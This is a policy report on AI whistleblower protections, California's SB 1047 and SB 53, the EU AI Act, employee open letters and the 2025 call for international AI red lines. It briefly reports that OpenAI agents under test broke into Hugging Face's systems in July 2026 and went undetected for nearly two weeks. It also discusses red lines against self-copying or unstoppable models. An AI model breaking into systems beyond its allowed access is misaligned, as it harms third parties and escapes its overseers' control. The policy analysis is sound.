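OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. It describes internal ways to report a problem, including an anonymous hotline, and confirms that staff may make legally protected reports to the authorities. Anthropic had admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements included non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. In October it added a similar promise about future agreements to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages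 severe risks. The policy also provided for anonymous reports that the company was breaking it. Anthropic had already planned such a reporting process in 2023, before the letter.

The two companies' promises largely met the first request and part of the second. Neither company agreed to let staff disclose confidential information publicly if internal channels failed. OpenAI made its changes on disparagement before the letter, and Anthropic made its changes after weeks of public argument about such contracts. The letter was part of that argument and may have influenced Anthropic's wording, but neither company has publicly named it as the reason for its promises.

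### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would apply to current and former employees and to independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect reports of "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

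The second half of that definition addresses the letter's main complaint, because it would let employees report dangers that no law yet covers. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that the whistleblower need only act in good faith. The bill is slightly stricter, since it requires a reasonable belief, and a sincere but unfounded fear would probably not qualify. Its wording may also cause difficulty, because the reportable problem is the company's failure to respond to the danger rather than the danger itself. An engineer who writes to a regulator the same day she finds a problem might have to explain how her employer had already failed to respond.

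The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act, but not to journalists or the public. It would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI publicly. But it would have stopped the company from using a contract to prevent him from going to Congress, because nobody could sign away the rights it creates.

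Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay, and compensation, including her legal costs. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme for securities fraud.

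Retaliation is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The bill borrows its burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. An employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would not settle every dispute, but it would place more of the burden on the employer, which holds the personnel records.

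The letter's part in this bill is fairly well documented, although not by the people who wrote the bill. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, called the letter's signers "the heart and soul of accountability" when he urged Congress to pass the bill. Saunders, one of the signers, had testified in September 2024 to a Senate subcommittee whose senior Republican, Josh Hawley, later co-sponsored it. But Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, justified the bill by pointing to AI companies' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements, the best-known of which Vox had exposed before the letter existed. The signers probably helped to show senators that the problem went beyond one company's exit contract, while Vox's reporting gave Grassley his main evidence.

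The bill has made little progress despite support from campaigners. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that a coalition of 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in June 2025 to back the bill. A year later the committee had taken no action, and only one of its 23 members had co-sponsored the bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

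In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, then proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But Senate Democrats blocked debate on that bill in July because of its cost and President Trump's military actions involving Iran, as MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. His bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. AI workers still had no federal whistleblower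 law of their own. If Congress does not act before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

### California and the European Union

California acted sooner with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and includes whistleblower protection. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, that it has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate.

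The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell each whistleblower every month what they have done about the report. Company directors must normally receive the reports at least once a quarter. This is the closest that American law has come to the letter's second request, although the law does not require an independent organisation to receive reports.

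SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it sets no such threshold. SB 53 also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A software engineer who discovers a dangerous result outside her own work may not qualify for the new protection.

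The letter may have strengthened the case for these clauses, but California State Senator Scott Wiener had proposed whistleblower protection four months earlier, when he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed that bill, and Wiener brought the idea back in SB 53.

A federal law could still displace California's. A draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026 contained its own whistleblower protections, but it also provided for preemption, which would remove the states' power to make their own rules on the same matter. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, one of the two members, confirmed that the draft would reach the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues report that by November Trahan was rewriting the part on frontier models so that it would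 override only weaker state laws. That change would make California's whistleblower clauses more likely to survive.

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to reports that a company has broken the Act. Lawmakers had approved this text before June 2024, so the letter did not influence it. The directive covers illegal conduct, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger can itself be illegal. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel through which insiders can report violations anonymously, and the directive's protection began to cover such reports in August 2026.

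European law also comes closest to the fourth request. The directive can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have not acted on her report in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill has a comparable rule.

### An engineer's options in 2026

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests a new model for biological risks in autumn 2026. She finds that it can guide people with little training past the mistakes that normally ruin an attempt to grow a dangerous virus. Her managers read the result and decide to release the model anyway. She does not know of any law that this would break.

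She is probably a covered employee under SB 53 because testing for such risks is her job. The law also lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one of the dangers it covers. But it excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so her case depends on uplift, meaning how much the model helps beyond what those sources provide. If her tests measured uplift, she has good grounds to report a catastrophic risk. Without that evidence, her legal position would be much weaker.

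| Whom she tells | SB 53, in force in California | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic risk | Protected if she reasonably believes the company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| The authorities | Protected on the same condition if she goes to California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protected on the same condition |
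| A member of Congress | Unclear, because the law does not name Congress | Protected on the same condition |
| A journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

She would be wise to begin with the company's anonymous channel and keep a record of the replies. If the company does nothing, she can take the test results to the attorney general. Her confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully prevent this, and if the company dismisses her for it, she can sue. She should also check whether the company is following its own published safety plan. SB 53 requires large developers to follow such plans, so a release that ignored the plan would be illegal after all. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports an illegal act to the authorities, including those who do not work on safety.

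If she moved to New York, she could rely on the state's ordinary whistleblower law, which covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring 50 victims. In Dublin or Paris, she could argue to the AI Office that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk. She might also be able to report to the AI Office from San Francisco, but European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from dismissing her.

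An employee who goes to a newspaper has little protection. She can say in general terms that she thinks the company is careless about biological risks, and if it has promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms, she can cite that promise. But if she hands over the test results, the company can fire her and perhaps sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to give up that power when every other channel had failed, but American law still leaves the decision to the employer.

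## The 2024 employee letter for California's SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, three months after the "Right to Warn" letter, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have made developers test whether their largest models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and let the state sue careless developers. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and a weaker law passed the following year.

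Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and both houses of the legislature had passed it by the end of August. According to Fortune, it would have been the first American law to require safety tests of large models. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both signed. Altman's company, OpenAI, opposed the legal duties Wiener proposed, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, negotiated over the bill's text and ended up mildly in favour.

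### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The compute threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. A start-up that spent $10 million or less adapting a large Meta model would have had none of these duties, and Meta would have stayed responsible for the adapted version.

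The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Most of the definition concerned misuse, but this third category covered part of what people mean by loss of control. A final clause added other harms of similar gravity.

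The definition depended on uplift, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model.

Before spending $150 million on training a model, for example, a company would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The company also had to publish a version with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

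The bill would have required the company to test the model before release, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The company could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement for the state's attorney general. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

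Under the bill, a company would have decided for itself whether to release a model, without official approval, and the attorney general could have challenged its judgement in court. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the company would have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For the $150 million model, the first penalty could have reached $15 million. A large AI company could easily have paid that, but the attorney general could also have claimed damages, which might have been enormous after a disaster.

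Wiener had already softened the bill by then. The version the Assembly's privacy committee considered in June required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, created a new state division to oversee developers, and let a court order the deletion of a model. KQED reported that Anthropic told Wiener in July it could not support the bill without changes. Anthropic preferred what it called a deterrence model, in which companies would choose their own precautions and pay if a catastrophe followed (The Nation, 2024). Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before any harm occurred. The final text required developers to take "reasonable care", a lower and more familiar legal standard, and dropped the new division. The attorney general could still act against an imminent threat.

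### The letter from the laboratories' staff

The employees published their letter on a website called Call to Lead. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their warning that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also wrote that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. They did not mention human extinction or ask for a pause.

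The letter's claim that testing was feasible was the part most useful to Newsom. Opponents were telling him that nobody yet knew how to test these models properly, and the signers included people who worked on safety at the companies that would have had to do the testing. But the letter contained no test results and no example of a model that had come close to helping with a weapon, so Newsom had to trust the signers' judgment, as readers of the "Right to Warn" letter had three months earlier.

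Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers, while Axios reported around 120 the same day. By the time of the veto, the bill's sponsors claimed more than 120, so the list had probably grown. Some signers were anonymous, though neither outlet said how many. The best-known signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems before he resigned. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researchers behind the June letter, also signed.

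The signers' employers disagreed about the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, had said that California should probably pass it. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, therefore agreed with Musk when he signed. According to Tech.co, the San Francisco Standard counted 37 signers from the companies that opposed the bill, with 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

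These 37 signers, about a third of the list, gave the strongest evidence in the letter because they contradicted their own managers on a bill that was close to becoming law. Google DeepMind employed roughly 2,600 people at the time, so its nineteen signers were less than 1% of its staff. The letter proved that some employees disagreed with management, but it could not show what most staff thought. Scott Wiener's office claimed that polls found even more support for the bill among tech workers than among the general public, but most tech workers do not build frontier models.

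### Letters from scientists and former OpenAI staff

The employees joined an argument that had been going on all summer. On 7 August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) had called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Lawrence Lessig was a law professor at Harvard, and the other three were AI researchers. The four pointed out that the bill required no licence, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not hold a developer responsible for a catastrophe that it had taken reasonable care to prevent. They also complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more regulation than potentially catastrophic AI systems did.

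Some investors had dismissed these dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that a company that believed this should not mind being accountable for preventing them. That reply is incomplete, because such a company would still have to pay for audits and lawyers. Their stronger argument was that the cost would fall on very few firms, because hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training.

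More than 70 academics supported the bill in another letter, published about a week before the employees' letter. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer would have to pay damages only if its model caused a critical harm and was above both thresholds, which no existing model had crossed. The harm also had to be one that an attacker could not have caused with a search engine or a weaker model, and the developer had to have failed to take reasonable care. A company that tested its model honestly and acted on the results would therefore have had a good defence even after a disaster.

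OpenAI objected mainly that the federal government should set AI policy. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that federal rules would serve innovation better than "a patchwork of state laws", as Digital Trends reported. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) answered their former employer on 22 August in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, arguing that Congress had shown no intention of passing serious AI rules and could override California's if it ever did. OpenAI had already promised much of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The main difference, in their view, was that the bill would force companies to show the public that they were keeping those promises.

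The two men listed cases in which they thought OpenAI had been careless. They alleged, for example, that it had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had claimed to have strict security despite a major breach. They admitted that none of this had caused a catastrophe. But their list was more informative than the September letter, because a legislator could ask OpenAI about each item.

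They also disputed that AI companies would leave California. OpenAI had hinted at leaving Europe over the AI Act but had stayed. Wiener pointed out in his own reply to the company, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so moving its head office to Texas would not have exempted it.

### The case against the bill

Many opponents believed that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of models alone. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition letter, called the bill's regulation of models rather than uses its fundamental problem and said no amendment could fix it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had made a similar argument about an earlier version in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, objecting that the builder of a large model might be liable for what somebody else did with it. Daniel Jeffries,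 who ran an AI start-up, told Fortune that lawmakers should deal with practical matters such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams.

Russell and colleagues asked in reply what the "application" was when a criminal used a general model to cause massive damage. A fine for misusing software would not deter someone planning mass murder, and the attacker could not compensate the victims. The developer is in a better position to prevent the attack. Regulating uses works well for a bank that screens loan applicants with AI, because regulators can find the bank and it wants to stay in business. It offers little protection against the attackers the employees had in mind.

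Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was the bill's most prominent academic critic. In Fortune, Li (2024) argued that no developer could predict every use of a model and that the threat of liability would make developers defensive. She was most worried about open models, which anyone can download and change because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. She wrote that a compulsory "kill switch" would scare people away from building on these models and cripple university research that depends on them. She also thought the $100 million threshold was arbitrary, and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

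Li was wrong about the kill switch. Assembly staff had explained in June that developers only needed to be able to shut down models they controlled, and the final text made this explicit. Her worry about open models was better founded. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards cheaply, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, this might have meant keeping the weights private. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described Wiener as a supporter of open models who thought the bill would reduce risk without burdening their developers too much. Russell and colleagues were more direct. They accepted that some open releases would not happen and thought this reasonable, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

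Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step". Both thought AI needed some regulation, but they disagreed about whether the possibility of a catastrophe, before one had happened, justified making some open releases legally risky.

In an opposing letter, titled *Open Letter*, Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez and others asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. The list of signers had 228 entries by mid-September, with at least four people listed twice. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University. Most of the other signers were founders, investors and engineers, including two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. At least five signers named Meta, Google or OpenAI as their employer, but far more laboratory staff had signed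 the letter supporting the bill.

Many of the signers' comments did little more than predict that the bill would kill innovation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a better argument. He said companies would have to guess what a court would later consider reasonable care, and the safest guess would be to copy everyone else, so safety practice would stop improving. The bill gave this argument some support, because it directed courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. But a protocol better than the others would have counted in a company's favour, so firms would also have had a reason to improve.

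Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also urged a veto, which was unusual because the bill came from their own party. In their letter of 15 August, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), they wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy". They thought the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers and neglected misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes, which were already hurting people. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that he wanted AI regulation but that this bill would have excluded people who build on open models.

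After Wiener amended the bill, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again to tell the speaker of the Assembly that the standards, benchmarks and tests the law would rely on were still badly underdeveloped. They preferred to prevent biological weapons through federal control of the physical tools and materials needed to make them. They also feared that if only a few giant companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulators and use it against smaller rivals. They liked parts of the bill, including its whistleblower clauses and public reporting.

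Their point about physical tools is serious, and the 2026 letter on DNA screening later asked Congress for something close to it. But screening DNA orders would not prevent a cyberattack, the employees' other example. The argument about influence is harder to accept here, because Google, Meta and OpenAI were all fighting the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that a developer in another state could publish an open model that Californians would then download. The developer would have escaped the law only if it did no business in California.

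The employees and the members of Congress contradicted each other about testing, and both were partly right. Companies could already test a model's knowledge of virology, but nobody could reliably estimate from the score how much more likely an attack had become. The bill required reasonable care rather than certainty, so imperfect tests would have been enough to comply, though they would have left a court with a great deal to decide.

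### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill one day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began by agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified while Congress did nothing. He therefore rejected OpenAI's main objection and one of Lofgren's.

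Newsom's first complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public might feel safer than it was. The employees had not answered this directly, since their letter was only about the most powerful models. The bill would not have covered a biological design tool that cost $5 million to train. State officials could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. California might therefore have needed a second law for specialised tools, but that is a weak reason to have no law for the largest models.

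Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in high-risk settings, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the "most basic functions" of a large system. This objection makes sense for a system that helps a hospital decide whom to treat, but it does not fit the misuse the employees described. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, and the danger depends on what the model can provide and whether its safeguards hold.

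Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. This was his best reason, and it exposed the letter's weakness. The signers worked at the companies that had this evidence but gave him none, perhaps because their confidentiality agreements did not allow it. Yet the bill would have produced the evidence Newsom said he lacked. Developers would have had to test their models, record the results and show them to auditors, and the attorney general could have asked for the auditors' full reports. By vetoing the bill, he left the state dependent on whatever companies chose to publish.

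Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed these comments while the text could still be changed. His statement appears in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for siding with growth over "doomerism", according to Roll Call. Lofgren also welcomed the veto. In a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she repeated that rules should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government.

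Newsom mentioned none of the letters, for or against, but he stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was thinking about the state's economy. The opponents' letters may have influenced him, or he may have needed no persuading. The employees did not get what they asked for, and no public document shows that they made his decision harder.

### The laws that followed

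When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, so it would be hard to accuse the group of favouring the bill. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In a passage that Scott Wiener's office quoted, the group also found that companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". This was some of the evidence Newsom had wanted, and it arrived nine months after the employees had written that severe risks might come soon. It did not prove them right, because better test scores do not establish that a model makes it easier for people to cause serious harm.

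Wiener used the report to support his next bill, SB 53, which his office said would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, recalled that Silicon Valley had fought SB 1047 fiercely and that one group of AI entrepreneurs had thrown a party to celebrate the veto. This time, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto.

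SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow plans for handling catastrophic risks, but the state cannot forbid them to release a model because it is too dangerous. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

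| Duty in SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Known credit to an employee letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety plan | Kept for the largest developers | Kept for the largest developers | None |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | None |
| Protect whistleblowers | Kept, for a narrower group of employees | Left to the state's general whistleblower law | An Assembly committee quoted "Right to Warn" in 2024 |
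| Be able to shut the model down | Dropped | Not included | None |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped | Lawmakers passed a similar ban in June 2025, then removed it in the final amendments | None |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Dropped, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors | No annual audit | None |
| Pay penalties of 10 to 30 per cent of training compute costs, plus damages | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |
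| Check customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Dropped | Not included | None |

SB 53 still requires companies to describe their precautions and report what goes wrong, but it drops most of SB 1047's other provisions, such as the ban on unsafe releases and the penalties that grew with the cost of the model. The employees had asked for companies to test their models and adopt reasonable safeguards. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their approach to both and follow it, but they have considerable freedom to decide how strict it is.

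The one documented use of an employee letter predates the September letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from June, opens with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn". Committee staff wrote that the bill would strengthen the "weak obligations" its signers had complained about. According to The Markup (2024), the bill's whistleblower clauses grew after the committee recommended expanding them; it also pointed to the reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements at about the same time. Wiener had included such clauses from the start, so the letter did not create them, but officials cited it while expanding a part of the bill that later returned in SB 53. No comparable record exists for the September letter. The sponsors' release on the veto only listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among the bill's many supporters,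 along with trade unions and Hollywood actors.

Illinois also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. In California, two bills introduced in February 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI companies, which SB 53 largely leaves to the companies. Under the original plan for SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, as first proposed, would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct, but would not require any developer to hire an auditor. Scientists again gave public support, with Hinton, Bengio and colleagues calling SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" in an open letter that Russell and Lessig also signed. Staff at AI laboratories had no visible part in the letter.

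In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They wanted the slowdown to be independently verified, according to Scott Wiener's office. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly, they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Wiener could only ask for a slowdown because SB 53 gives California no power to order one.

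## The 2025 calls for international red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In autumn 2025, campaigners published two texts that asked for limits no country could enforce alone. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on things that AI must never do, or that nobody may do with it. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building AI far more capable than people. The call depended on a slow round of UN meetings and summits, while a US Senate bill from Bernie Sanders quoted the Statement about five months after its release. Sanders later proposed a ban of his own.

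### The call for red lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The signers urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to have them in operation by then, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". They warned of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass manipulation, threats to security, mass unemployment and human rights abuses, and wrote that people might soon find it hard to keep meaningful control of AI.

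The organisers' FAQ, updated since the launch, gives ten examples of possible red lines. Some would prohibit uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or passing it off as a human. Others would prohibit types of system, such as models that can copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down immediately. None of the ten deals with unemployment, and it is unclear what a red line against unemployment would forbid.

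About 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, and more than 300 had by July 2026. They included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did two legislators who had written AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Brando Benifei in the European Parliament.

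The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* also noted signers with current or past jobs at Baidu and xAI.

These signatures showed governments that senior people at rival companies accepted limits in principle, but not which limits they accepted. The organisers deliberately endorsed none of their ten examples, so Pachocki could sign even if he objected to all ten.

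### What a red line needs

A red line works only if it defines the forbidden act, lets someone check whether a company has committed it, and carries a consequence. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 shows the value of checking. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret weapons programme.

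One of the organisers' examples would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the two conventions. The part about the conventions adds little, because they bind governments and software cannot break them. The word "facilitate" is the larger problem because, read strictly, it would ban any AI system that teaches biology well. A model that explains how to grow cells in a dish helps vaccine researchers every day and might one day help an attacker.

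Uplift would give governments a more usable test. They could, for example, forbid the release of any model that lets untrained people complete twice as many steps of a dangerous procedure as people with only a search engine. Inspectors could measure this in a controlled trial with a harmless virus. The trial would be slow and would have to take place before release.

Drafters would also have to decide whether safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, are enough to comply. If they are, inspectors should test the model with the safeguards on and try to get round them. Otherwise, some models already on sale might be illegal, because by 2025 leading companies rated their newest models as a medium to high risk for biological misuse, according to the FAQ. The example red line sets no penalty. It also covers only deployment, so a company could build a model that designs pathogens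 and keep it on its own servers, where someone might steal it.

The cyber example is more precise. It would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and describes three cases that the ban should cover at a minimum:

- tools that let novices trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords;
- attacks on well-defended infrastructure that an AI system carries out from start to finish by itself;
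- the discovery and use of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

Inspectors could test for the second case by running an agent against a copy of a power company's network, which is quicker and safer than a trial with a virus. The third case is harder to apply because it depends on how fast defenders work. The same agent could be legal while software companies repair flaws quickly and become illegal once they fall behind.

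The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows a gap in this wording. The OpenAI agents that broke in were part of a test, not a released product, and Hugging Face's servers may not count as critical infrastructure, so the line would probably not have applied. Inspectors who examined only products on sale would have missed the agents. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release of 3 September 2026 from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

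The cyber example has no penalty either. The organisers point to OpenAI's own policy, which commits the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber abilities until it has adequate safeguards. A halt would be a real consequence, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the policy applies and can rewrite it.

Scientists had already proposed a way to make compliance easier to check. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western researchers agreed on in Beijing in 2024, put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a red line. Inspectors would then not have to catch companies breaking the rules. But passing tests does not prove that a large model will never cross a line, and nobody can yet prove it mathematically.

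### Vagueness and enforcement

Margaret Mitchell objected in 2023 that nobody could tell which systems the pause letter covered, and the same objection applies to the red lines call. The organisers answer that scientists and diplomats should define the lines together. This is sensible diplomacy, since governments rarely adopt a text that campaigners have drafted. But it also makes the call easy to support, because it postpones disagreements over how to define "facilitate" or "uncontrolled".

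For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty, national laws to carry it out, and an independent body to check compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations. The organisers answer doubts that rivals could agree by citing the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons that governments negotiated during the Cold War. They add that smaller countries produced the 1997 ban on landmines without the largest military powers.

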